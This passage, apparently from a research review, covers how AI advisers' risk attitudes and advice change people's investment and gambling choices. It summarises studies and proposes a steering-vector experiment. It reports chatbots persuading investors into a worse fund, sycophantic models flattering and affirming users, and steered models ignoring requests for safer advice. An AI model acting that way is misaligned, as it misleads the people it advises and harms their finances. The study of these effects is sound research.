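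The 0.4% figure is a poor measure of how many people accepted the risk, because participants in that group would have held risky assets even if they had never logged in. The group that received only advice is a better comparison for chatbots. In that group, the share of people holding only cash fell by about a third, so the advice led some people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. It did not draw more people into the game, since about 80% of people in every group had signed up.

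Participants in the default group also strayed further from the algorithm's recommendations after a week in which every risky asset had lost money, even though the losses were random and not evidence of bad advice. Among people who only received advice, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

How closely people follow an algorithm's advice may also depend on whether a human adviser is involved. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this in 2021 with visitors to two branches of a German savings bank. A neural network trained on about a million past loans predicted whether borrowers would repay. Bankers then saw its risk ratings and gave their own final recommendations, which were about as accurate as the network's.

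In the main comparison, 87 customers each had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten personal loans. They decided once alone and again after advice from either the AI or a banker working with it. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the advice came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

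Yang and colleagues report a gap of 21.3 points for riskier loans and a gap of 9.4 points, which was not significant, for safer ones. On a rough calculation, the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. They also report that a banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%, but that figure comes from the logarithm of the payoff, which gives extra weight to loans that lost nearly everything, so it isn't an average gain in euros.

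A third group received the bankers' recommendations without learning that AI was involved, and followed the advice about as closely. In an online follow-up, people's prior beliefs about the accuracy of AI and of bankers didn't explain the gap either. Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to emotional trust. If so, customers were not responding to better information. They were also not necessarily becoming more willing to take risks, because following advice about a risky loan can mean turning it down.

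### Taking more risk with the same attitude

Suppose a saver keeps all her money in the bank because she has never heard that shares tend to return more than deposits. She expects no extra return from shares, so by the textbook formula she should hold none, whatever her risk aversion (γ). Then an adviser persuades her to expect an extra 4 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 18%. If her γ is 3, she should now hold 41% of her money in shares.

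She has gone from holding no shares to holding 41% in shares without adopting anyone else's attitude to risk. A study that compared her with unadvised savers would find a large increase in risk-taking, all of it due to information. If she went on to hold 62%, the proportion that suits someone with a γ of 2, the last 21 percentage points might reflect a change in attitude, but the study would measure only the total increase.

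Three tests can help to separate information from attitude:

| Test | If the advice gave her information | If the advice changed her attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds: does the effect vanish when she already knows all the odds and payoffs? | It vanishes | It remains |
| Efficiency: does she get a better return for the risk she bears? | Often | No |
| Own preference: do her choices move closer to the preference she stated before the advice? | Yes | No, they move towards the adviser's preference |

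The Essex participants knew every payoff and probability, and advice still changed what they did. Knowing the odds was not enough for them to work out which portfolio to hold, because few people can do that calculation in their heads. The advice supplied the answer, which is also information. The known-odds test therefore works only with choices simple enough for people to see what follows from the odds, such as a sure £10 against a coin toss for £20.

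Researchers can test efficiency with the Sharpe ratio. At Vanguard it rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382, which can reflect better diversification but not a greater appetite for risk. However, the ratio measures the portfolio's performance, so the client may have learned nothing even though it improved.

An unchanged ratio, as in the South Korean pension study, is harder to interpret. If the saver in the example mixes cash with one broad share fund, her ratio is 4/18, or 0.22, whether she holds 41% or 62% in the fund. It would also stay at 0.22 if she held 10% because she underestimated the returns and then moved to 41% after learning more. So although a better ratio is evidence of better information, an unchanged one doesn't show that her attitude has changed. A person who starts with everything in cash has no initial ratio to compare, yet her risk-taking may change most.

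The own-preference test needs a measure of risk attitude taken before the advice, and the Essex experiment has one. By that measure, advice alone cut the average loss from £10.00 to £5.37, bringing people's decisions closer to what suited them. The algorithm based its advice on each participant's own γ, so it had no risk attitude of its own to pass on, apart from its designers' rounding.

But the researchers scored participants against the same γ that the algorithm had used. Anyone who copied the recommendation would have been scored as losing nothing, even if γ, estimated from a single choice between lotteries worth about £1, was completely wrong for them. A second, separate measure of each participant's preference would be a fairer benchmark. Giving some participants advice meant for somebody else, as the random recommendations in Listo's registered trial might do, would also show whether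 people follow advice because it fits them or just because they received it.

The measure matters because portfolios alone don't show why Vanguard's clients changed their holdings. An investor who went from 25% to 40% in equities may have been correcting a mistake, or she may have been a cautious person whom none of the five glide paths suited.

### Persuasion when risk attitude cannot matter

The chatbot experiment by Greubel and colleagues, with its two index funds, is useful here as an extreme case. Investors first decided how much to put into a fund in each of six periods, between 15 and 100 units. Only then did they see the exact fees and, in most groups, talk to an adviser about which fund to use. The advice therefore came too late to change how much they put at risk. Both funds tracked the same index, so an investor who paid in x units each period ended up with

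final value = (x − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

One fund charged an order fee of 2 units and a management fee of 9%, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 45 units, the amount left after fees, before market growth, is 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. Market growth multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the first fund pays more whether the market rises or falls. For someone investing 100 units, the amounts are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second fund always pays more. Cautious and bold investors with the same amount to invest should therefore choose the same fund.

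Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. That rose to 87% when a chatbot promoted it and fell to 34% when a chatbot promoted the other one. Even among investors who put in 67 units or more, the share choosing the better fund fell from 88% without advice to 48% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. When the advisers were ordinary people who earned a commission, the share choosing the better fund differed by 31 percentage points depending on which fund they promoted, compared with more than 50 points with either chatbot.

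The chatbots and human advisers mostly made arguments about fees and seldom mentioned risk. When they did mention risk, investors were less likely to follow their advice, particularly if the adviser was human. So the advisers persuaded investors without transferring their attitudes to risk.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the three tests. Investors knew the fees and the odds on the index, yet the chatbot that promoted the worse fund still changed their choices. It left them with a poorer return for the risk they bore, and it moved them away from the better fund, which they must have preferred because it paid more in every outcome. For the same reason, a change in risk attitude cannot explain their choices. They had trusted a bad recommendation, yet all three results would seem to rule out helpful information and point to a change in attitude.

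The tests therefore detect good information better than they detect a changed attitude. A changed attitude becomes a more likely explanation when people's choices also follow the adviser's own attitude to risk. In that case, clients of a bold assistant would accept simple gambles they had earlier refused, and clients of a cautious one would refuse gambles they had earlier accepted, even when neither assistant had discussed those gambles.

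## Convergence, agreement and lasting change

Advice can change how much people differ from one another as well as how much risk they take on average. If one assistant gives every saver the same recommendation, cautious and bold savers should end up closer together. A sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for what they already favour, might push savers further apart, because bold savers would hear mostly reasons to be bold and cautious savers mostly reasons to be careful.

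### An agreeable assistant that drew people together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested which effect is stronger. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, ranging from sharing money with a stranger to forecasting a company's earnings. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards putting more money in a share fund or keeping more in savings. In about a third of cases, they then decided straight away. In the rest, they first chatted for around three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, usually starting with a ready-made message stating which way they were leaning. In half of the chats the chatbot had ordinary instructions, and in the other half it was also told to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

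Even with ordinary instructions, 62% of the points the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. The added instruction increased this to 77%.

For each decision, the researchers labelled one leaning "up" and the other "down", and estimated

choice = α + β₀ × up + β₁ × chat × up + β₂ × chat × down + error

where "up" is 1 for people leaning up and 0 for everyone else, "down" is the reverse, and "chat" is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. The unit is the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat. The gap between the two sides is β₀ without a chat, and a chat changes it by β₁ − β₂.

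Without a chat, the gap between the choices of people leaning up and those of people leaning down was 1.03. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. After the more sycophantic chats it shrank by only 0.033, which could be chance. Sycophancy does seem to push people apart, but in ordinary chats another effect outweighed it. Yet 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

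The most likely explanation is that the chats contained useful information. Someone leaning towards shares has probably already thought about the higher returns, so the few points the chatbot raises against shares may affect her more than the many it raises in favour. Ordinary chats also reduced people's errors on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra thinking time is a weaker explanation. People who had no chat decided sooner, but the more sycophantic chats lasted as long as the ordinary ones and hardly changed the gap.

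The more sycophantic chats affected people's confidence more than their choices. Participants rated how confident they were that the best answer lay on one side of a threshold, and these chats moved the ratings of the two sides 0.12 standard deviations further apart. After a flattering conversation, a saver could therefore choose the same portfolio she would have chosen without it, but feel more confident in her choice.

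These results depend partly on the model. GPT-4o still made people converge when it had the more sycophantic instructions, but GPT-5.2 did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models, all of which raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, so everyday use probably resembles the ordinary chats more than the flattering ones. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often.

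When the gap between people who lean opposite ways shrinks by a fifth, the overall variation in choices falls by less than a fifth, because most of it is among people who lean the same way. If half of people lean each way and the variation on each side stays the same, the standard deviation of all choices falls by about 5%.

### The seven risky decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann classed seven of the thirty tasks as involving risk:

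| Task | What participants chose | What a higher answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | Smallest sure payment they would take for a ticket with an even chance of $3 or nothing | Bolder |
| Portfolio | How much of $1,000 to put in a share fund instead of a savings account paying 2% | Bolder |
| Production | How many gallons of cola to make before knowing the demand | Bolder |
| Probability equivalent | Chance of winning $3 that would be worth as much as a sure $0.30 | More cautious |
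| Water | How many of 100 barrels to save for a season with uncertain weather | More cautious |
| Hint | How much to pay for a hint about a coin toss that is right 60% of the time | Unclear |
| Vote | Whether to pay $0.30 to vote for a policy that would earn them $2 | Unclear |

Across these tasks, the gap between the two sides was 0.81 standard deviations without a chat. Ordinary chats reduced it by 0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 0.23 to an increase of about 0.06. The more sycophantic chats increased it by 0.049, which could also easily be due to chance. In the other 23 tasks, ordinary chats reduced the gap by 0.159, but the difference between the two kinds of task could also be due to chance (p = 0.40). For the yes-or-no tasks, these estimates use people's certainty instead of their answer, which lowers the reduction across all 30 tasks from 0.216 to 0.137.

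The evidence on risk is compatible with the general pattern but too imprecise to establish it. When each task was analysed alone, the widening was significant only in the task about how much to pay for coffee, and not in the certainty-equivalent or portfolio tasks.

These results can't show whether average risk-taking changed. After ordinary chats, people who leaned towards higher answers in the risky tasks gave answers 0.096 standard deviations lower, while those who leaned towards lower answers hardly changed theirs. The figure combines tasks, and a lower answer is bolder in the probability and water tasks, so lower answers overall don't necessarily mean more caution.

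Even within a single task, researchers could not tell from the gap whether the average had shifted. Suppose that, without a chat, people leaning up would sell the lottery ticket for $1.60 and people leaning down would sell it for $1.00. If the chatbot made both groups more cautious and lowered their prices by $0.20, to $1.40 and $0.80, the gap would still be $0.60. If it moved the prices to $1.50 and $1.10 instead, the gap would shrink to $0.40, but with equally large groups the average would stay at $1.30. To find a change in average risk-taking, researchers would have to compare the average answer with and without a chat. They would need to do this separately for each task, or first reverse the answers in tasks where a higher answer is more cautious.

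Two of the published portfolio conversations show how a chatbot can agree with users and still steer them towards the middle, although nobody knows what either participant would have chosen without the chat. One participant, who was leaning towards savings, told the ordinary chatbot that a 15% fall in the fund would be upsetting. The chatbot approved of the caution but suggested putting 20% in the fund, and the participant invested $200 of the $1,000. The other participant, who was leaning towards the fund, talked to the more sycophantic chatbot. It praised the willingness to take risks but later suggested an even split for "peace of mind", and the participant invested $650.

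### Feeling right and choosing differently

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more worrying conclusion in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves roughly 5.2 on a seven-point scale of being in the right, compared with 4.2 among those whose model disapproved. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post.

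Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming model with a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chat and no neutral model, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. If people would have rated themselves at 5.2 without a chat, the affirming model changed nothing and the disapproving one made them doubt themselves. The closest equivalent in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the comparison between more sycophantic and ordinary chats, where the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider after the more sycophantic ones. This effect is in the same direction as the one Cheng and colleagues found.

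The outcomes also differ. Cheng and colleagues asked how people felt about something they had already done and what they intended to do next, while most of the thirty decisions had real money at stake. Agreement alone may make someone feel justified without persuading her to move another $200 into shares. The increase in confidence after the more sycophantic chats fits this explanation.

People in a conflict also tend to favour their own side, so affirmation can shift the average of the whole group. Some savers lean towards caution and others towards risk, so a sycophantic assistant that supported both equally strongly would make them differ more without necessarily changing their average. It would raise average risk-taking if most of its users already leaned towards risk, or if it supported bold users more strongly than cautious ones.

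The two studies also differed on which kind of assistant people preferred. Participants in the conflict experiments said they were about 13% more likely to return to the affirming model than to the disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide.

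### One recommendation for a whole population

Suppose savers would put 50% of their money in shares on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an assistant advises all of them to hold 70%. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.4, a saver who would have held x% ends up with

new share = 0.6x + 0.4 × 70 = 0.6x + 28

The average rises to 0.6 × 50 + 28 = 58%. Adding 28 to everyone's share doesn't affect the spread, so the standard deviation falls to 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. A saver who would have held 20% now holds 40%, and one who would have held 90% now holds 82%. The boldest savers become more cautious even though the advice recommends a larger share than the average saver would have held.

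This calculation assumes that everyone asks, receives the same number and gives it the same weight. If only half of savers ask, and they are otherwise like the rest, the average rises to 54% and the standard deviation falls to about 17. If everyone asks but 40% adopt the advice completely and 60% ignore it, the average still rises to 58%, but the standard deviation falls only to 18.3. The same average weight can therefore produce strong convergence or very little, depending on how much individual weights vary.

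Savers also use different assistants. If assistants' recommendations varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and savers chose among them at random, the standard deviation of portfolios would be √(12² + (0.4 × 15)²) = 13.4 points. If the recommendations had a standard deviation of only 5 points, it would be 12.2. Models' risk attitudes may vary less than people's, and if their advice does too, having several competing models would preserve little variety in portfolios.

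Personalised advice changes the calculation more. Suppose the advice to each saver is

advice = A + g × (x − 50)

where A is the average recommendation and g is how closely the advice follows what the saver would have chosen alone. With a weight of w, the average share becomes 50 + w(A − 50), and the standard deviation becomes 20 × [1 − w(1 − g)]. With w = 0.4, and ignoring the limits of 0 and 100%, this gives:

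| Advice | To a saver who would hold 30% | To a saver who would hold 70% | New average | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone (A = 70, g = 0) | 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Partly personalised (A = 70, g = 0.5) | 60% | 80% | 58% | 16 |
| Fully personalised (A = 70, g = 1) | 50% | 90% | 58% | 20 |
| Exaggerates the saver's view (A = 50, g = 1.5) | 20% | 80% | 50% | 24 |

The average recommendation determines how far the average saver moves, while g determines whether savers become more alike. Fully personalised advice can therefore lead everyone to take more risk while leaving the differences between them unchanged. A study that measured only convergence would miss this shift.

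The ordinary chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reduced the gap between the two sides by 21%, which corresponds to w(1 − g) = 0.21. If people gave the chatbot's views a weight (w) of 0.4, g would be about 0.5, so its advice to the two sides would differ about half as much as the two sides did. This estimate is rough because the chatbot often raised considerations without recommending a figure.

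Financial advice could have a higher g. The models that Bakshi and colleagues audited recommended 48 to 72 points more in stocks to households that stated their willingness to take risk as 10 than to those that stated it as 0. If these households' own choices would differ by less than that, such advice would move their choices further apart even without any flattery.

### Whether the change outlasts the conversation

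The long-run effect depends on whether savers start each new decision from their previous year's holding or from their original views. Suppose they receive advice to hold 70% every year. If they start from the previous year's holding, the average rises from 58% to 62.8% after the second year and 65.7% after the third, while the standard deviation falls from 12 points to 7.2 and then 4.3. If they return to their original views before each conversation, the average stays at 58% and the standard deviation at 12 points.

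A decision can also last because nobody revisits it. Someone who puts 61% of her pension in shares instead of 49%, and keeps it there for twenty years, will have about 10% more money on average if shares return 4 percentage points a year more than her other investments. She will also have borne more risk throughout, even if her attitude to risk went back to normal the day after the conversation.

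Researchers have tested whether AI has a lasting influence on people's perceptions, reported actions and feelings, but none of the studies that follow measured risk attitude.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people can learn an AI's bias. Participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. The researchers trained an AI on answers from people who had a slight bias towards "sad". Half of the sets were sadder, but the AI called about 65% of all the sets sad.

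A new group judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the AI. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. The first answers are the important ones because the AI's answer for that set could not have influenced them. Participants called 49.9% of sets sad when working alone. With the AI, their first answers were "sad" for 56.3% of sets overall and 61.4% in the last block, roughly three-quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's.

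The bias did not grow this way among participants who saw other people's answers, but those people were much less biased than the AI, so there was less bias to learn. When participants saw the AI's answers but believed a person had given them, their bias grew, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI.

This drift resembles risk contagion between people, with two differences. First, the AI kept giving answers throughout the 300 trials, so the experiment shows that its bias carried over to new cases, but not that the bias lasted after the AI stopped giving answers. Second, the task had correct answers, and participants had reason to think the AI was good at it. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a source that seems superior can be perfectly rational. A comparable effect in finance would be a change in beliefs about how dangerous investments are, rather than in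 risk attitude.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tracked people for longer. They had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobbies group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate in the first group from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

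These figures show that a single conversation can be followed by action weeks later, but not how much the conversation changed what people did. Someone who already planned to see a doctor, and was told to by GPT-4o, could truthfully report following its advice. The study relied on people's own reports and didn't randomly assign them advice that pointed in a particular direction, so it can't measure pass-through. People more often followed advice they had found surprising, which is some evidence that they weren't just hearing their own plans repeated. They also more often followed a model that flattered them, although the overall score for sycophancy made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues warn that such links may reflect differences between the people rather than effects of the advice.

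Repeated use could also change how much weight people give to an assistant's advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model every day for five days. Some of the models had access to earlier conversations or to the person's answers to a survey, and others had no information about the user. How competent, useful and close the model seemed changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Because every group talked to a model, part of the change could have come from taking the same survey each day. If trust grows with use, advice that has little effect in a one-off experiment might have a larger effect after months of use.

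Longer use can change preferences too, at least about AI itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen...* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen to use AI for emotional support. Someone who comes to prefer confiding in an assistant may consult it about more decisions, which would give its risk attitude more chances to affect what they decide.

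Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could have missed a lasting change of this kind, because each participant made some decisions after a chat and others without one, in random order. If a chat about the share fund also made someone bolder in a later task without a chat, the difference between the two sets of decisions would understate the chatbot's influence. Comparing the risky decisions people made alone before and after their first chat would help to reveal such an effect, although practice and tiredness could also change their choices.

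*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of career planning, where people's commitments matter beyond the experiment. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to think about their careers either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. They ran the trial with students and again with a national sample, and those who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. Both groups did the same exercises, so the difference probably came from the conversation rather than the reflection. But lower commitment could mean that people became more willing to try something uncertain, or that they lost the confidence to pursue a risky career they had already chosen.

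## An evaluation that could detect the effect

No experiment so far has measured all three of a model's risk attitude, the advice it gives and the later choices of the people it advised. A study that did could show how much of the attitude carries over to users' choices, and whether the rest is lost between attitude and advice or between advice and choice.

### What a test without people can show

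Researchers can do part of the work without participants. They can offer a model gambles, ask it to advise invented clients about the same gambles, and estimate expression from the two sets of answers. Université Côte d'Azur's *Project Pref-AIdvisor*, which runs until March 2027, takes a similar approach. Its team tests popular models with classic protocols from experimental economics to identify the preferences and beliefs behind their advice.

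Tests like these can also put a rough upper limit on the effect. If two models recommend that the same clients put 53% and 57% in shares, the clients' average allocations should differ by no more than four percentage points. The gap could be larger only if clients overshot the advice or responded to something besides the figure, such as a vivid account of a market crash. Model-only tests are therefore a cheap way to decide which differences are worth a study with people.

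They can't show how much of the four points would carry over to people's decisions. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that chatbots affect society largely through their users' decisions. Those users leave out facts, argue back, ask a spouse, or forget the conversation.

### One model in three versions

A study could better isolate the effect of risk attitude by randomly assigning participants to cautious, neutral and bold versions of a single model. Comparing GPT's users with Claude's would not isolate it, because the two assistants also differ in knowledge, tone and length of reply.

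The easiest way to make the versions is to write the attitude into the model's hidden instructions. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), such prompts shifted every tested model's score on a standard questionnaire about investors' risk tolerance, though models that reason before answering responded less consistently. Prompts don't always work, as Ouyang and colleagues found with their retrained Mistral 7B.

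A steering vector changes the model's internal state instead. At each of its layers, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers add another list, the vector v, multiplied by a strength c that they choose:

new activations = old activations + c × v

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built vectors for risk in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They had the model choose between two gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100, then paired the gamble it chose with a new random one. They repeated this for 3,000 choices and used the gambles the model kept to map its preferences. They then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and used a regression to find which activations were associated with the gambles it preferred. They used the regression's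 coefficients as the vector.

A positive c made the model more likely to gamble, for example by choosing an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and a negative c made it less likely. A vector built from the model's stated certainty equivalents also shifted its choices, but one built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect.

However, Zhu and colleagues found that steering with the vectors also shifted the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses. Researchers using such a vector could therefore mistake the transfer of a belief about how risky something is for the transfer of an attitude toward risk.

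Researchers may be able to avoid this by steering only the late layers, since choices responded most to steering there and ratings responded most to steering in earlier layers. But even when Zhu and colleagues steered the final layer, the bold version described some offences in milder terms. Researchers should therefore have every version estimate the relevant risks, and should reject any vector that changes the estimates.

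Steering also works better on some models than others. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, steering did poorly at making Qwen and Gemma models cautious about enormous stakes and did better on Llama. Further training was more effective, raising the share of safe choices from about 2% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the method. Training three copies of a model is a reasonable fallback, but it could alter other behaviour, so the copies would need the same checks.

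### Graded steering and its effect on people

Researchers have already used steering vectors in a large experiment with people, to vary a trait other than risk attitude. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 70B more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to build a bond with the user. They used five steering strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no steering) to +1 (very warm).

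Before the main experiment, 297 people rated conversations at different treatment strengths. Perceived warmth rose linearly with strength, and the replies stayed coherent. The researchers then assigned about 400 UK adults to each strength and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. This gave them a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as treatment strength rises.

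People found the model most engaging and became most attached to it at +0.5, and both measures fell at +1. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but the coldest version also produced many, so the warm versions as a group produced no more than the cold ones. A study with only two groups could have concluded that warmth had no effect on goodbyes.

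Advice about risk could easily have a nonlinear effect too. A mildly bold assistant might persuade a timid saver, while a very bold one might seem reckless to her. Detecting this would require at least three versions of the assistant, and five would be better.

Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompting. One extra unit of steering raised warmth by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.78 for an equivalent change in GPT-4o's prompt and 1.83 for one in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner partway through, strongly steered versions' scores moved by less than 0.25 points, while prompted versions' scores dropped by about four.

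That resistance is useful in an experiment because participants can't change their assistant's assigned risk attitude by asking. But an assistant that ignored a client's request for something safer would give bad advice. A steered model could express its risk attitude more strongly than an ordinary assistant would, so a study that finds an effect with steering should repeat the test with prompts.

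Increasing the warmth vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be due to sycophancy. A boldness vector could likewise make a model more agreeable, cheerful or certain. Researchers can keep the facts constant by giving every version the same sheet of expected returns and chances of loss. To keep confidence constant, they can have raters score how sure the replies sound and adjust the versions until the scores match.

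An experiment that controls everything except the recommendation could miss part of the effect, because a real assistant's caution may work partly through its tone and the facts it selects. One solution is to run two experiments. The first isolates the recommendation by using a template that fixes the facts and wording and varies only the recommended level of risk. The second lets the model write freely, to measure how much larger or smaller the effect becomes in something like normal use.

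### Checking the advice itself

A setting that changes how a model gambles may leave its advice unchanged or shift it in the wrong direction. When Zhu and colleagues used the certainty-equivalent vector to steer Gemma towards caution, it completed a sentence about riding a motorcycle by calling the experience "absolutely amazing". When they steered it towards risk, its completion mentioned the dangers. A single completion proves little, but it is a good reason to check the model's advice before running a study with paid participants.

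The check should cover whole conversations, because a model's advice in a live chat can differ greatly from its own choice, as it did in the charity experiment. Researchers could write a few hundred client scripts with five messages each. In each script, the client asks what to do, asks whether the assistant is sure, mentions that she may need the money in three years, objects that the plan sounds wrong for her, and finally asks for a figure. Every version gets the same scripts, and raters who don't know which version they are reading record the recommended share after each reply.

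Suppose the cautious and bold versions' own choices are 60 points apart, and they first recommend 40% and 70%. Expression then starts at 30/60, or 0.5. If they recommend 46% and 60% by the fifth message, it falls to 14/60, or 0.23. A client would act on the later advice, so a study designed around the first figure would expect an effect about twice as large as the one it could find.

Scripts won't anticipate everything people say, so the researchers should repeat the coding on the conversations that participants actually have.

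### Choices before, during and after advice

The main outcome should be a choice with known odds and real money. A participant could be offered a gamble with an even chance of £20 or nothing, along with a list of sure amounts from £5 to £15. She marks the lowest amount she would take instead of the gamble. The computer then picks one amount from the list at random. If it is at least as high as the amount she marked, she receives it. Otherwise she plays the gamble. She has no reason to misstate her lowest amount, because her answer doesn't affect which amount the computer picks. If the gamble is worth £10 to her but she marks £8, she may receive £9 instead of the gamble.

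Participants would make these choices four times:

1. Alone, before any advice, with several gambles and a small portfolio task.
2. With the assistant, which they can question for as long as they like.
3. Alone again on the same day, with new gambles that the conversation did not cover.
4. Alone a month later, again with new gambles.

The gambles have to differ from the ones the assistant advised on. Otherwise, a participant who was told to hold out for £11.50 could simply remember the figure and repeat it. Some of the new gambles should offer a small chance of a large prize, and others a small chance of losing most of a sum the researchers have provided. Participants should not risk their own savings on advice that the researchers have deliberately made bold.

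Stating a first answer may also make people cling to it. Half the participants could skip the first round, and comparing them with the rest would show how large this effect is.

One conversation may not be enough to have a lasting effect. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, four weeks of talking to the warmer models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about six points out of 100 compared with the colder ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. So some participants should consult the assistant repeatedly before the final round.

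The study needs two groups besides the three advised ones. A no-advice group makes the same choices and spends the time between them reading about something unrelated. This shows whether practice alone makes people more cautious or more careless. An information-only group sees each gamble's odds and average payoff, and how to calculate that average, but gets no recommendation.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
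|---|---|
| The information-only group and all the advised groups move towards the average payoff by the same amount | People learned to calculate |
| The cautious and bold groups differ while advised but not afterwards | People followed the advice and kept their own attitudes |
| The two groups still differ on new gambles the same day | Some of the attitude carried over, at least briefly |
| They also differ a month later | The change lasted |
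| Only their portfolios differ afterwards | The advice changed beliefs about investments |

Even the third and fourth results are not conclusive, because participants may guess what the study is about and try to be consistent with the assistant they met. Paying for every choice discourages this, as would asking for the final choices in a survey that doesn't mention the assistant. The researchers can also use the tests that separate information from attitude on each participant's stated beliefs.

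### Estimating the three shares

Let M be the model's own certainty equivalent for a gamble, A the amount it advises, D the participant's decision with advice, and L her later decision alone. The three shares are then

expression = (A_bold − A_cautious) / (M_bold − M_cautious)

pass-through = (D_bold − D_cautious) / (A_bold − A_cautious)

carry-over = (L_bold − L_cautious) / (D_bold − D_cautious)

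With invented averages for the £20 gamble:

| | Cautious version | Bold version | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own certainty equivalent (M) | £7.00 | £13.00 | £6.00 | – |
| Advice (A) | £8.50 | £11.50 | £3.00 | Expression 0.50 |
| Decision with advice (D) | £8.40 | £9.50 | £1.10 | Pass-through 0.37 |
| Later decision alone (L) | £8.70 | £8.92 | £0.22 | Carry-over 0.20 |

Transfer is the gap in clients' decisions divided by the gap between the models' own choices, which is 1.10/6, or 0.18. The lasting part is 0.22/6, or less than 0.04. Dividing one gap directly by the other avoids the error that comes from multiplying averages taken from different clients.

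A regression can use all five groups at once:

L = α + ρ × first choice + θ₁ × information + θ₂ × cautious + θ₃ × neutral + θ₄ × bold + error

Each group's variable is 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else, so each θ is a difference from the no-advice group. The lasting gap is θ₄ − θ₂. The effect of the facts alone is θ₁. If θ₁ lies between θ₂ and θ₄, the two kinds of advice moved people in opposite directions relative to the facts alone. Comparing θ₄ − θ₁ with θ₁ − θ₂ shows whether boldness or caution had the larger effect. People who skipped the first round need a separate analysis without the first-round term.

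The carry-over shares become unreliable when the gap in the denominator is small. If the advised groups differ by only 10p, a chance difference of 10p a month later would look like complete carry-over. Researchers should report the gaps in pounds first and calculate carry-over only if the advice clearly changed decisions.

### How many people it would take

The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues gives a realistic idea of how noisy such data are. Among 400 people, being assigned the aggressive recommendation raised the volatility of final portfolios by 2.146 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.266. The effect was easy to detect because it was about eight times its standard error.

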